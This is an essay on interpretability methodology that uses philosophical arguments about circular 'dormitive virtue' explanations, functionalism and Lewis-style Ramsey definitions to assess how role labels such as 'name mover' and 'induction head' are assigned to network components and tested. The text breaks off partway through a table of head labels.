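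When researchers leave a definition unstated, their reaction to an apparent counterexample can reveal it. *Functional Explanations and Reasons as Causes* (Sayre-McCord, 1989) describes a similar pattern in explanations of action. Suppose Isolde wants above all to see her beloved alone, and believes that the best way is to slip out of her room unnoticed. If she stays in her room, though nothing stops her and she hasn't forgotten or changed her plans, we conclude that we were wrong about what she wanted or believed. We don't treat her as an exception to the rule that people act on their strongest wants. Sayre-McCord concludes that this rule is part of what "want" and "believe" mean in such explanations.

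Researchers can try this on a name mover by finding sentences where the head copies a name as usual but the model gives the wrong answer. One researcher might say that the head moved the name and later layers didn't use it, while another might say that the head "wasn't acting as a name mover" on those sentences. The second researcher uses the model's answer to decide when the label applies, so the label can't explain the answer.

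### An effect with a name is still an effect

Cummins (2000), in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, applies Molière's joke to scientific laws. According to psychology's Law of Effect, rewards make behaviour more frequent. For example, a pigeon pecks a key more often when pecking brings food. But Cummins thinks that citing the law only restates the pigeon's behaviour in more general terms. Similarly, people who watch a mouth form one consonant while hearing another tend to hear something like the consonant the mouth appears to make. Psychologists call this the McGurk effect, and nobody thinks the name explains it. For Cummins, such laws describe what happens, and we still need to find out why.

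A role label may help a researcher predict what an ablation will do without explaining how the network works. People likewise predicted the tides for centuries from tables that did not explain them, and Newton's explanation did not improve their predictions.

An ablation result is an effect in Cummins's sense. Suppose removing head 7 halves a model's accuracy at choosing names. This could be an important discovery, but it is another fact about the model that needs explaining. If "name mover" means only that removing the head has this result, the term names the effect without explaining it, as "McGurk effect" does.

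Cummins is criticizing explanation by laws here. He offers functional analysis as the alternative, and he thinks effects can help us choose between analyses. One machine might multiply by the method children learn at school, and another by adding the same number over and over. Both give the right products, but the repeated adder takes twice as long to compute 24 × N as 12 × N. Nobody would develop a theory of multiplication just to explain this delay, but the delay is evidence of the machine's procedure. The evidence isn't conclusive, because someone could build a machine that calculates how long a repeated adder would take and waits that long before answering. The pattern of errors after an ablation can provide the same kind of evidence, as it did in the pair-comparison network. A drop in accuracy alone is much less useful, since many different procedures would produce one.

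### Three worries about independence

Philosophers have debated the same problem for *functionalism*, the view that what makes something a pain or a belief is the role it plays in a system, whatever it is made of (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Functionalism*, 2004). In *Functionalism and The Independence Problems*, Bradley (2012) uses a deliberately simple version in which pain is the property that causes wincing, so "pain causes wincing" becomes "the property that causes wincing causes wincing". Bradley distinguishes three worries about such statements and argues that none is serious.

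If pain is by definition what causes wincing, it seems that pain could not exist without causing wincing. This conflicts with David Hume's principle that there are no necessary connections between distinct things. Bradley admits the conflict but thinks functionalists can accept it, because a necessary link between pain and wincing would not make every law of nature necessary. The fundamental laws could still have been different, and there could have been a world without pain.

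The worry has even less force for parts of networks. If the later layers change, head 7 may stop affecting the model's choice of name even though its own weights are the same. It would then lose any label that depended on that effect. The head's connection to the answer is therefore not necessary.

Another worry is about meaning. "Pain causes wincing" now looks true by definition, but scientists are supposed to discover causal laws by investigation. Bradley replies with a method of Rudolf Carnap's that divides the statement in two:

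```
Ramsey sentence:   Some property causes wincing.
Carnap sentence:   If some property causes wincing, then pain causes wincing.
```

The Ramsey sentence makes a factual claim that could be false, while the Carnap sentence only settles how to use the word "pain". Together they are equivalent to the original statement. We can divide a claim about a name mover in the same way if its definition mentions only the model's answers. Only the factual part, "some head makes the model produce the right name", needs an experiment, because "if some head does so, the name mover does" just settles how to use the term "name mover".

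Ned Block objected in 1990 that the meaning of "dormative" (his spelling) already explains why a dormative pill is followed by sleep, so we have no reason to suppose a causal connection as well. Bradley answers that the definition includes causing sleep, so anything that fits it must cause sleep. A connection in meaning between two descriptions doesn't rule out a causal connection between the things they describe. For example, "the cause of the fire caused the fire" is trivially true, but the cause may have been a faulty wire, which did start the fire.

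Bradley is right about causation, but a description can pick out a cause without explaining its effect. If a faulty wire caused a fire, "the cause of the fire" refers to the wire but doesn't explain the fire as "a faulty wire" does. Sayre-McCord agrees that a state can be linked to its effects both by definition and by causation. But he notes that distinguishing words from things doesn't settle whether an explanation is good, because explanations depend on how we describe things.

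The remaining worry, and the important one for role labels, is that the explanation is empty. If we ask why someone winced, it hardly helps to hear that she had a property that causes wincing. Bradley replies that this answer excludes some possibilities. It means that the cause was inside her, rather than a mad scientist controlling her muscles, and that her state was of a kind that routinely causes wincing, rather than a freak firing of nerves. He grants that a full explanation would describe the underlying mechanism, but the incomplete one at least narrows the search for it.

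How much it helps to say that a part of a network produces an effect depends on which possibilities were still open. If a chatbot can search the web, "something in its weights produced the answer" excludes the possibility that it looked the answer up. For a model with no tools, the same statement excludes almost nothing. "Head 7 does it" is more informative, because it identifies which of the model's 144 heads to examine.

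Bradley also points out that realistic roles involve more causes and effects than the one in his example. Injury and loss cause pain, and pain causes anxiety and calls for help as well as wincing, so saying that someone is in pain tells us much more than saying that she has a property that causes wincing. This is a good reply when researchers can check a role's several causes and effects separately, but not when a label's only content is one drop in accuracy.

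An example from Jerry Fodor, which Bradley discusses in a note, shows how easily an explanation can name an inner cause and still fail. Suppose someone says that people answer questions correctly because they have a universal question-answering device in their heads. The device is an internal and reliable cause, but its one capacity is as hard to understand as the person's. Fodor's remedy is to define roles using only the operations of a Turing machine, an idealised computer whose basic steps are extremely simple. Bradley thinks that stressing internal causes removes much of the problem, but Fodor's remedy seems better because it builds roles from operations that are easy to understand.

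### Why the doctor's answer can seem acceptable

Taylor describes a puzzle about explanations of the form "F reliably does φ because it has a φ-ing virtue". Molière's doctor gives one when he says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormitive virtue. Nearly everyone agrees that his answer is bad, yet some respectable theories in current metaphysics seem to allow answers like it.

Critics argue that explaining why opium induces sleep by its dormitive virtue is circular if the virtue is just the fact that opium reliably induces sleep. If the virtue is something more, they argue, the explanation refers to a mysterious entity. Critics also object that the explanation leaves out the causal details, or that a power to cause sleep is too specific to be one of the basic powers in nature.

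On the other side, philosophers called dispositional essentialists hold that at least the most fundamental properties are powers to behave in certain ways, and that these powers explain the laws of nature. Alexander Bird, for example, says there is no ten-ton sphere of uranium because uranium is disposed to chain-react and explode before reaching that size. Other philosophers allow explanations in which one fact holds in virtue of a very similar one, as when a wall is red because it is scarlet.

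Taylor proposes that an explanation must report a real dependence of one thing on another, and that the dependence must be of a kind that suits the context. The doctor's answer meets the first requirement only if opium has a power distinct from the pattern of its effects, and Taylor leaves open whether it does. Even if it does, the answer might be acceptable in a metaphysics seminar but ridiculous in a medical examination, where people usually want a causal mechanism, which they can use to intervene.

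Half of the dilemma is less troubling for neural networks. A head isn't mysterious, because researchers can read its weights and record its activations. But an explanation must still identify the kind of dependence that the question calls for. "Head 7 is the one that matters" may be enough for someone deciding which head to disable. As an explanation of how the model chooses a name, it identifies a real dependence but omits the mechanism.

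Even the doctor's answer has some content because, as Taylor observes, it attributes the sleep to the opium rather than to the sleepers or their surroundings. If the patients took their opium in wine and the wine made them sleep, the claim that the opium has a dormitive virtue would be false. A doctor could test this by giving some patients only the wine and others only the opium. Patching one head while leaving the others alone similarly tests where a cause lies.

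### The role and what fills it

Much of the difficulty comes from confusing a role with its filler, the thing that plays the role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a division among functionalists along these lines. Suppose that a certain kind of nerve activity plays the role of pain in humans. *Role* functionalists identify pain with the property of being in some state that plays that role, while *realizer* functionalists identify human pain with the nerve activity itself.

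Whether "pain" refers to a causal role or to the state that fills it affects what the word can explain. If the nerve activity that fills the role fully accounts for a wince, the general property of being in *some* state with that role seems to play no further part in causing it. Philosophers call this the causal exclusion problem, and it is one reason some of them prefer to identify pain with the state that fills the role. An interpretability researcher can avoid taking sides by stating separately what the role is, which component fills it, and how.

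| Claim | What it adds | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Something in the model makes it produce the right name. | The cause is inside the model. | The answer came from an outside source, such as a search tool. |
| Head 7 makes the model produce the right name. | The cause is in a particular head. | The model does just as well without head 7, and no spare part takes over. |
| Head 7 copies a name from earlier in the sentence, and later layers choose the name with the most support. | The head contributes by a particular operation. | Head 7 turns out to copy something else, or later layers ignore what it copies. |

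Saying that something in the model produces an effect may explain nothing, but specifying that attention head 7 produces it by copying does add information. Sharkey and colleagues recommend describing a component by both what activates it and what happens afterwards. A label based only on the model's final answer leaves out what activates the component and every step from there to the answer.

Identifying the filler does not always improve an explanation. Bradley imagines a conductor who is irritated because someone coughed. The person was Bob, but unless the conductor particularly dislikes him, "someone coughed" is the better explanation because it leaves out an irrelevant detail. Likewise, a researcher who wants to know why several models make the same kind of mistake may not care which head is responsible in each. But "someone coughed" still includes the operation, coughing, whereas "someone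 did whatever irritated the conductor" leaves out both the operation and the filler.

### Defining two parts together

In a circuit, one component's role often depends on another's, so their definitions may mention each other. David Lewis showed how this apparent circularity can be harmless. He set out the method in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) and illustrated it with a detective story in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972).

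A detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body: Y set a time bomb in the attic, X met Z in the billiard room and gave him a lead pipe, and so on. The names are new to the listeners, and the detective never defines them one at a time. But the rest of the story uses familiar words, so the listeners understand that X, Y and Z are whichever three people did all this. If they find that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard and of no other trio, they can conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

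The general recipe is to write the theory as one long sentence, replace each new term with a variable, and say that something fits all the variables at once. The result is the theory's Ramsey sentence. Each new term then names whatever fills its place. Here is a two-part example for a network that adds two-digit numbers:

```
There are components x and y such that

   x sends y a signal exactly when the two last digits add up to 10 or more, and
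   y adds the two first digits, plus 1 if it receives a signal from x.
```

If x is the carry part and y is the tens part, then for 27 + 15, x sends its signal because the last digits add up to 12, and y computes 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. The final 2 comes from elsewhere in the network, so the answer is 42. If a researcher blocks the signal, y should give 3 and the network should answer 32. For 21 + 15, x should send nothing, so blocking the connection should make no difference.

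Each part's description mentions the other, but neither mentions getting the right sum, so both pass the substitution test. They avoid a vicious circle because they are also tied to things that we can identify without knowing which component is x or y, namely the digits and the sums of digits. Remove those ties and we get "x sends y a signal, and y receives a signal from x", which is true of almost any two connected components. (The tens part still has to add single digits, so a full explanation would go on to analyse how it does that.)

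Lewis even allows circular definitions. We might define red as the property that tends to cause sensations of red, and sensations of red as the states that red things tend to cause. Both definitions could be correct, although nobody could learn the two meanings from them alone. Similarly, researchers who define two components only by reference to each other may be right, but they haven't yet told us what either component does.

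The method also covers theories that fit the facts imperfectly or in more than one way. If no trio even nearly fits the detective's story, the story is false and its names refer to nobody, just as "the moon of Venus" refers to nothing. If the detective gets one time wrong and the story nearly fits a single trio, the names can still refer to them. If two trios fit equally well, Lewis is inclined to say that the names refer to nobody, just as "the moon of Mars" refers to nothing because Mars has two moons.

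Requiring a unique match causes a problem for networks with duplicate parts. If two pairs of components both fit the carry story, "the carry part" would have no definite reference. The Ramsey sentence would still be true, because it requires only that at least one pair fit. Lewis remarks that the detective's story would explain just as much if it began "There exist X, Y and Z such that". A researcher who finds duplicates can therefore keep the explanation and change "the carry part" to "a carry part".

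### When the evidence is circular

A well-defined role can still rest on bad evidence. *Evidential circularity* occurs when researchers support a component's role with the same evidence they used to select the component, or with a result of the same optimisation that selected it.

*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009) warns of one form of this, known as double dipping, in which researchers use the same dataset to select something and to measure it. The measurement is misleading unless it is independent of how they made the selection. In an example from *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, researchers record neurons before and after a manipulation and find no overall change. They then group the neurons by initial activity and find that the quiet ones became more active and the busy ones less active. Chance alone can produce this pattern. Some neurons look quiet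 in the first recording only because they happened to be less active than usual, and they will usually be closer to their average in the next.

Choosing the head with the largest ablation effect carries the same risk. Suppose a model has 100 heads and removing any one of them does not change its accuracy on average. On a limited sample of sentences, each removal will still appear to raise or lower accuracy a little. If these errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the largest apparent drop will typically be about 2.5 points. A researcher who selects that head and reports the 2.5 points as evidence of its role is reporting sampling error, since the expected drop on new sentences is zero.

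Researchers can test for evidential circularity by asking whether the result could have contradicted the claim, given how they chose the component. They can then repeat the measurement on data they did not use to choose it. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) does this for whole circuits in language models, measuring how well both newly found circuits and those from earlier published analyses reproduce the model's behaviour on held-out examples.

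A circular definition is still circular if it passes this test. If a doctor gave opium to a thousand new patients and they all fell asleep, that would be excellent evidence that opium causes sleep, but "it has a dormitive virtue" would explain the sleep no better than before. Conversely, "head 7 copies names" isn't a circular definition, but a researcher who checks it only on the sentences used to select head 7 has circular evidence for it.

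New data can also fail to expose another kind of circular evidence. Rubinov (2023), in *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience*, defines a circular analysis as one that tests a model in a way it can hardly fail and then accepts it for passing. The model may pass because of noise, as in double dipping, or because it redescribes something researchers already know. Rubinov illustrates this with a picture of a duck with its head thrown back, which also looks like a skvader, an imaginary winged hare. More pictures of ducks in this pose would seem to confirm that they show skvaders. Rubinov estimates that this problem affected more than three thousand studies of brain networks over about a decade.

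The remedy is to compare the new claim with what existing knowledge already predicts, rather than with an alternative nobody believes. Suppose researchers already know that a head attends to the first name in a sentence, and someone proposes that it "tracks the subject". If the subject is always the first name in the test sentences, more sentences of the same kind will support both descriptions. The researchers need sentences such as "After Mary called, John left", in which the first name is not the subject of the main clause. If the head still attends to "Mary", the simpler description was enough.

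## Stating the capacity to be explained

The simplest protection against both kinds of circularity is to write down what the network can do before looking for the parts that do it. Cummins's definition also requires this, because it relates a part's function to a capacity of the whole. Without a stated capacity, almost any effect of a part could count as its function, since almost any effect contributes to something the whole does. "The model keeps track of people" is too vague to guide a search. A usable statement specifies what the model does, on which inputs, by which measure, and compared with what.

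Take the task on which Wang and colleagues found the name movers. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", GPT-2 Small tends to continue with "Mary". Researchers call this indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". A statement of the capacity might read:

- **Capacity:** ending the sentence with the name that has appeared once, not the one that has appeared twice.
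- **Inputs:** sentences of this form, with two names of one token each.
- **Measure:** the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John".
- **Contrast:** the same sentence with the second "John" changed to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer.

The scores here are *logits*, the raw numbers that a model gives to every possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain why the difference between two logits is a good measure for this task. If a head raises the score of every name by 2, "Mary" might get 15 and "John" 12 with the head in place, and 13 and 10 without it. The difference is 3 either way, so the head has no part in choosing between the two names, although someone who looked only at Mary's score would conclude that it helps the model pick the right one. The head does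 help the model produce a name at all, which is a different capacity.

### The same task, different heads

Zhang and Nanda also measured how much these choices matter. They corrupted the second "John" in 500 sentences, then replaced one head's output at a time with its output on the intact sentence and measured how far this restored the right answer. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. In some runs they corrupted the word by replacing it with the other name, and in others by adding random noise to the numbers that represent it.

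Wang and colleagues had already sorted the important heads into groups. Besides the name movers, there are duplicate-token heads, which signal that a name has occurred before; S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name; and negative name movers, which make the right answer less likely.

| Method and measure | Name movers (of 3) | Duplicate-token heads (of 2) | S-inhibition heads (of 4) | Negative name movers (of 2) |
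|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap, probability | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Noise, probability | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Swap, logit difference | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

All three methods missed most of the name mover heads. But when Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first mentions of both names instead, almost every method found all three of these heads.

This last change altered the question. Swapping the second "John" for "Mary" keeps the same two people in the sentence and changes only which one is repeated, so the patching traces how the model tells them apart. Replacing the first two names with random ones traces where the model handles the names themselves. Both questions are reasonable, and they probably have different answers.

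Other differences in the table look more like faults of measurement. After the swap, the model gives the original answer an average probability of only 0.03, so a head that works against that answer can't lower its probability by more than 0.03. The threshold for detection was 0.027, so one of the negative name movers, which lowered the probability by 0.022, was missed. Noise causes a different problem. On intact sentences the name movers give 0.58 of their attention to the right name, but with noise they split it almost evenly, 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, in which case the results may partly reflect how it processes nonsense.

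Accuracy can also miss effects, because it changes only when an effect is big enough to change the model's answer. This is one reason *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends using several measures. In the small network with a spare copy of a₁ and a₂, removing one copy could halve the output without changing any answer, so the copy would seem to do nothing if accuracy were the only measure.

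### One task or several?

Researchers usually define a task by the examples they collect for it, and then look for one circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when the examples don't belong together. They mixed addition problems with questions about boxes, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the object in one of them. On this mixture they ran a standard circuit search in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scored each circuit by its *faithfulness*:

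```
faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) / (full model − baseline)
```

Each term is a logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one. For the baseline, the researchers overwrite every component. A circuit scores 1 if it performs as well as the full model and 0 if it performs no better than the baseline.

| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
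|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half and half | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The two tasks evidently use different machinery, since neither task's circuit works for the other task. But the mixed examples produced a single circuit that scored well on both. Nearly all of its connections (98%) also appeared in at least one of the separate circuits. Someone who believed the mixture was one task could not have discovered the mistake from the score.

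A circuit found on one variant of a task may fail even on another variant of the same task. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four standard tasks by changing the wording, difficulty or subject matter, then compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task. Each variant's circuit worked for the other in only 43 pairs. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits worked for the other variant, and in 7 pairs neither did. A circuit found on questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on such questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

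The name task can also be divided. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each sentence and found that the circuits fall into clusters. In GPT-2 the clusters depend heavily on the order of the names, while in Pythia, another small model, they depend on smaller details of wording.

This doesn't mean that every rewording needs its own mechanism. In the pairs where neither circuit worked for the other wording, the two circuits still typically shared 45% of all the connections found in either, compared with 54% where both worked, so much of the mechanism seems to be common to both. But a researcher who has tested only one order of names should claim a role only for that order and treat the other as an open question.

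### How much a circuit varies

Even with the task and the model fixed, a search can find different circuits on different runs. To measure this variability, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, calculated the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 Small for each input. The standard deviation across inputs was often about half the average effect. Most circuit searches use a faster method that estimates the effects from gradients. With that method, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

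They then drew 100 new datasets at random from the original one, allowing repeats, and used each to search for a circuit. This procedure, the *bootstrap*, imitates the chance variation in collecting a limited sample. Averaged over models and tasks, two such circuits shared 56% of the connections found in either. The figure was 100% for GPT-2 Small on making verbs agree with their subjects, and 33% for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on choosing a year later than the one in the prompt. On the name task it was 67% for GPT-2 Small, and rose to 88% when the researchers generated new sentences instead of resampling the old ones.

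The search settings also affected which circuit was found. For the later-year task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of the same method returned circuits of 10 and 28 connections. Their reported overlap of 0.086 means they shared three connections. Each circuit's output differed from the full model's on about a fifth of the examples, so a researcher could not use performance to choose between them.

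Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap under the bootstrap is above 80%. One of the eight combinations of model and task for which they list figures meets this threshold. Their measure may be too harsh, because it counts every connection equally, and they allow that a core set of connections could be stable while the rest vary. Some evidence for such a core comes from 330 circuits for the later-year task in GPT-2 Small, found with many different settings. Only 464 of the 32,491 possible connections ever appeared in these circuits, and a few appeared in more than four-fifths of them. Someone who wants to give a role to one head could therefore report how often that head appears across circuits, which is more useful than a single diagram of the whole circuit.

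### The circle between capacity and parts

Researchers can state the capacity first and still revise the statement later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), what belongs to a mechanism depends on what is relevant to the phenomenon it explains, so a different phenomenon generally means a different division into parts. But what researchers learn about the parts also leads them to redescribe the phenomenon.

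Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* discusses the example of CLIP, a model trained to match images from the internet with the text that accompanied them. CLIP seemed to recognise objects, until researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple and CLIP classified it as a phone. Inside the model they found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. "Recognises objects" was therefore a poor description of what CLIP does. A better description would mention writing in the picture and lead us to expect the same mistake with other objects and labels.

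Neuroscientists face a version of the problem that is harder to resolve, which Francken, Slors and Craver (2022), in *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms*, call a "cycle of kinds". As *Language and/or memory* points out, researchers can observe a capacity such as memory only through some task. To find out whether two tasks draw on the same capacity, they often check whether the tasks engage the same mechanism in the brain. But to judge whether two mechanisms are the same, they must decide which differences matter and which surrounding conditions to exclude from the mechanism, and both decisions depend on the capacity they want to explain.

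Comparing task variants involves the same circularity. Rai and colleagues used circuits to judge whether two variants of a task rely on the same mechanism. They first had to decide how many connections a circuit may contain (they kept the top 5%) and how large a drop in faithfulness counts as a failure (a drop larger than resampling the test examples would produce by chance). These choices are sensible, but someone with other purposes could choose differently and count more or fewer mechanisms.

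This circularity is harmless as long as each new description could turn out to be wrong. Suppose a researcher claims that head 7 helps the model choose between two names, then finds that the head has no effect when the names come in the other order. She could restrict the claim to one order and test it on new sentences, where it could fail again.

She could instead decide that sentences in the other order are not "genuine" cases of the task, because head 7 isn't involved in them. No sentence could then count against her, because she would exclude any sentence on which head 7 has no effect. In the previous section, a researcher used the model's answer to decide when the label "name mover" applied, whereas here she uses the head's effect to decide what the label is supposed to explain.

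A simple check is whether someone who knows nothing about head 7 could tell which new sentences the claim covers. They could if the condition is "the repeated name comes first", because they can read that off the sentence, but not if it is "the model uses head 7".

The check also applies to Rai and colleagues' proposed remedy, which is to group examples by which connections matter for them and then find a circuit for each group. Different circuits for different groups would be unsurprising, because the method uses those connections to form the groups. Rai and colleagues sensibly treat the groups as hypotheses and test whether each group's circuit works better for its own examples than for others. If the groups also differed in a way a reader could see, such as the order of the names, that would be stronger evidence that the model has several ways of doing the task.

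### Choosing and testing on the same prompts

A revised claim needs new prompts because the old ones have already helped to shape it. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed how badly reusing data can mislead. They scanned people's brains as they looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. Using all the scans, they selected the spots in one region whose activity differed between any two conditions. They then divided the scans into two halves, trained a program on one half to tell the conditions apart, and tested it on the other.

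The program identified both the type of object and the judgement with more than 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. But it did equally well when the researchers replaced the scans with random numbers. When they selected the spots without using the test half, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the judgement also fell to chance, while accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75%. The circular analysis had produced one false finding and exaggerated another, even though it had a separate test half, because the researchers had already used that half to select the spots. They also reviewed 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008 and found that 57 had at least one analysis with this kind of flaw, though it did not always affect the main claim.

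The earlier example of 100 useless heads shows where the error comes from. This time, measure effects on a scale where 1 means that restoring a head brings back the whole of the right answer. Suppose each head's measured effect varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging over 25 prompts reduces this to 0.5/√25 = 0.1. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, then

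```
chance that one head's estimate is below t     =  Φ(t / 0.1)
chance that all 100 estimates are below t      =  Φ(t / 0.1)^100
this chance is one half when                   t ≈ 0.246
average value of the largest estimate          ≈ 0.25
```

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A head picked in advance would have a 0.6% chance of seeming to have an effect of 0.25 or more. The chance that at least one of the 100 does so is 46%. Run the winner on 25 fresh prompts and its expected effect is zero.

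Selection can also hide a real effect. If one of the 100 heads has a true effect of 0.2 and the other 99 have none, that head will rank first only about one time in three, because noise usually lifts at least one of the others above it. With 100 prompts instead of 25, the noise halves and that head ranks first about nine times in ten.

Holding some prompts back for the test is much easier with language models than with brains, since researchers can produce thousands of sentences from a template. If they rotate which prompts they hold back, they have to repeat the selection each time, or the test prompts will influence it.

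Held-out prompts don't help if the researcher tries several measures on them and reports the best. *Preregistration*, which means recording the measure, the contrast and the threshold before seeing the results, removes that freedom. It also guards against honest forgetting. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers who switch between looking at their data and testing it so many times that they lose track of which came first. Three measures, two ways of spoiling a word and two choices of word make twelve analyses. If their errors were independent, the best of 1,200 results from useless heads would typically be about 0.33. (Real analyses of the same prompts overlap, so the true figure would be lower.)

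A matched control task helps catch a different mistake, attributing a real effect to the wrong capacity. For the name task, a control might be "When Mary and John went to the store, Peter gave an apple to". This sentence has nearly the same words and is still completed with a name, but no name occurs twice. A head that signals repetition should therefore matter only for the original sentence, while a head that copies names should matter for both.

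## Describing what the part does without mentioning that capacity

After writing down the capacity, researchers need to describe each component in terms that someone who had never heard of that capacity would understand. This *independent description* covers what the component responds to, what it does with that input, and what it passes on. "These units register whether the first pair differs" was an independent description because a reader could check it without knowing that the network judges relations.

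Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, borrow two terms from neuroscience to describe what a unit does. Its *receptive field* is its sensitivity to the input, and its *projective field* is its effect on the output. Activations show only the receptive field. For example, a unit in an image classifier may be highly active on a picture and yet lower the score of the correct class.

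Circularity usually enters through the description of a part's output, because "its effect on the output" easily becomes "its effect on whether the model is right". In a language model, it is safer to describe what the part writes, as in "it raises the score of whichever token it attends to". This description can be true whether or not the token is the right answer.

### Where the description comes from

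An attention head's weights fall into two groups. The *QK weights* (for "query" and "key") determine how much one token attends to another. The *OV weights* (for "output" and "value") determine what the head writes when it attends to a given token. Researchers can study either group without running the model on the task.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) did this for the name movers of GPT-2 Small. They took the model's internal state at a name, multiplied it by a head's OV weights as if the head attended to nothing else, and converted the result into scores for the next token. For each name mover, the same name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of trials, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The test doesn't involve a second person or a gift, so it supports "this head copies names" without assuming anything about how the model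 picks the right name.

In very small models, the weights can show a complete mechanism. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) reports a fairly simple structure in the weights of two-layer transformers that complete repeated patterns. Only three dimensions of the weights accounted for how the mechanism emerged during training. In larger models, a head receives a mixture of outputs from many earlier components, so its weights show only what it would do with cleaner input.

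Attention patterns show what a head does with real input. The most neutral input is a string of random tokens, repeated once. It contains no grammar, facts or people, so a head that attends from each token to its earlier copy must be matching tokens. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. They scored every head on how much it attended to the previous token, to the earlier copy of the current token, and to the token after that copy.

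Testing a head on random tokens can also miss what it does. Head 0.10 (head 10 of layer 0) did not stand out as a duplicate detector in this test. On ordinary web text, it attends strongly to the current token, but when that token is a repeated name, it attends to the earlier occurrence. The test did not include names, so it could not have shown this behavior.

The most demanding test of a description uses a large sample from the full range of the model's training text. This guards against a description that holds only for sentences the researcher wrote. It also shows how much of an attention head's activity the description leaves out, which a narrow test cannot show.

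### How two heads complete a repeated pattern

The standard example of an independent description is the *induction circuit*, which Barez and colleagues use as a case study three times in their 2026 survey. It consists of two attention heads in different layers that together complete a string of the form A B … A with B. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works.

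In the string "red fox ran red", the first head, a *previous-token head*, attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about that earlier token forward.

| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | nothing useful |
| 2 | fox | "preceded by red" |
| 3 | ran | "preceded by fox" |
| 4 | red | "preceded by ran" |

At position 4, the *induction head* in a later layer compares the current token, "red", with these additions. Only the one at position 2 matches. Say that a match scores 5 and everything else scores 0. An attention head turns scores into weights by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total, which here is e⁵ + 3, or about 151.4:

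```
                          red      fox      ran      red
score                      0        5        0        0
attention weight         0.007    0.980    0.007    0.007
```

The head then copies what it attends to. If full attention to a token would add 4 to its logit, "fox" gains 3.92, while "red" gains 0.05 across its two positions and "ran" gains 0.03. The model becomes much more likely to continue with "fox". If a researcher ablates the previous-token head, no position matches, and each gets a quarter of the attention. "Fox" and "ran" then gain 1 each, and "red" gains 2 because it occurs twice.

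The rule works for any A and B, so the circuit doesn't need to have learned anything about foxes. It needs two layers because the induction head uses what the previous-token head has written. Olsson and colleagues never saw induction heads form in ordinary one-layer models.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tries to explain *in-context learning*, a model's ability to use earlier parts of a prompt to predict later ones. It measures this ability by comparing the model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. It defines an induction head by two much narrower properties on repeated random tokens: the head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one, and it raises that token's logit. Neither this definition nor the description of the previous-token head mentions in-context learning.

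Evidence could therefore refute the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning. In models with more than one layer, the heads appeared during the same short stretch of training in which the gap between the two losses grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4. Ablations strongly supported the claim in small models without ordinary neurons, but for large models Olsson and colleagues had mainly correlations, and they called the evidence preliminary.

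The description also predicts mistakes. On the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book, models got better during that stretch of training at finishing "Dursleys", a name that had already occurred. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. If "induction head" had meant "a head that helps the model learn from context", the label would not have predicted this mistake.

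Whether a description of a part is independent of the capacity depends on which capacity is being explained. If the question is why a model completes A B … A with B, then answering that it has heads that raise the logit of B after A B … A is nearly as circular as saying that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. The two-step account still explains the completion, because neither step completes the pattern alone. The first step only copies a token's identity one position forward, and the second, which matches and copies, needs that information.

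### The labels in the name circuit

Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that contribute to picking the right name, and sorted them into seven classes. They started from the output and worked backwards, first finding the heads that directly affected the choice between the names, then the heads that affected those, and so on. All 26 therefore entered the circuit because of some effect on the task. What they then said about each class is a separate matter. (The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, the person whose name occurs twice.)

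| Label | Heads | What the description mentions | Evidence from outside the task |
|---|---|---|---|
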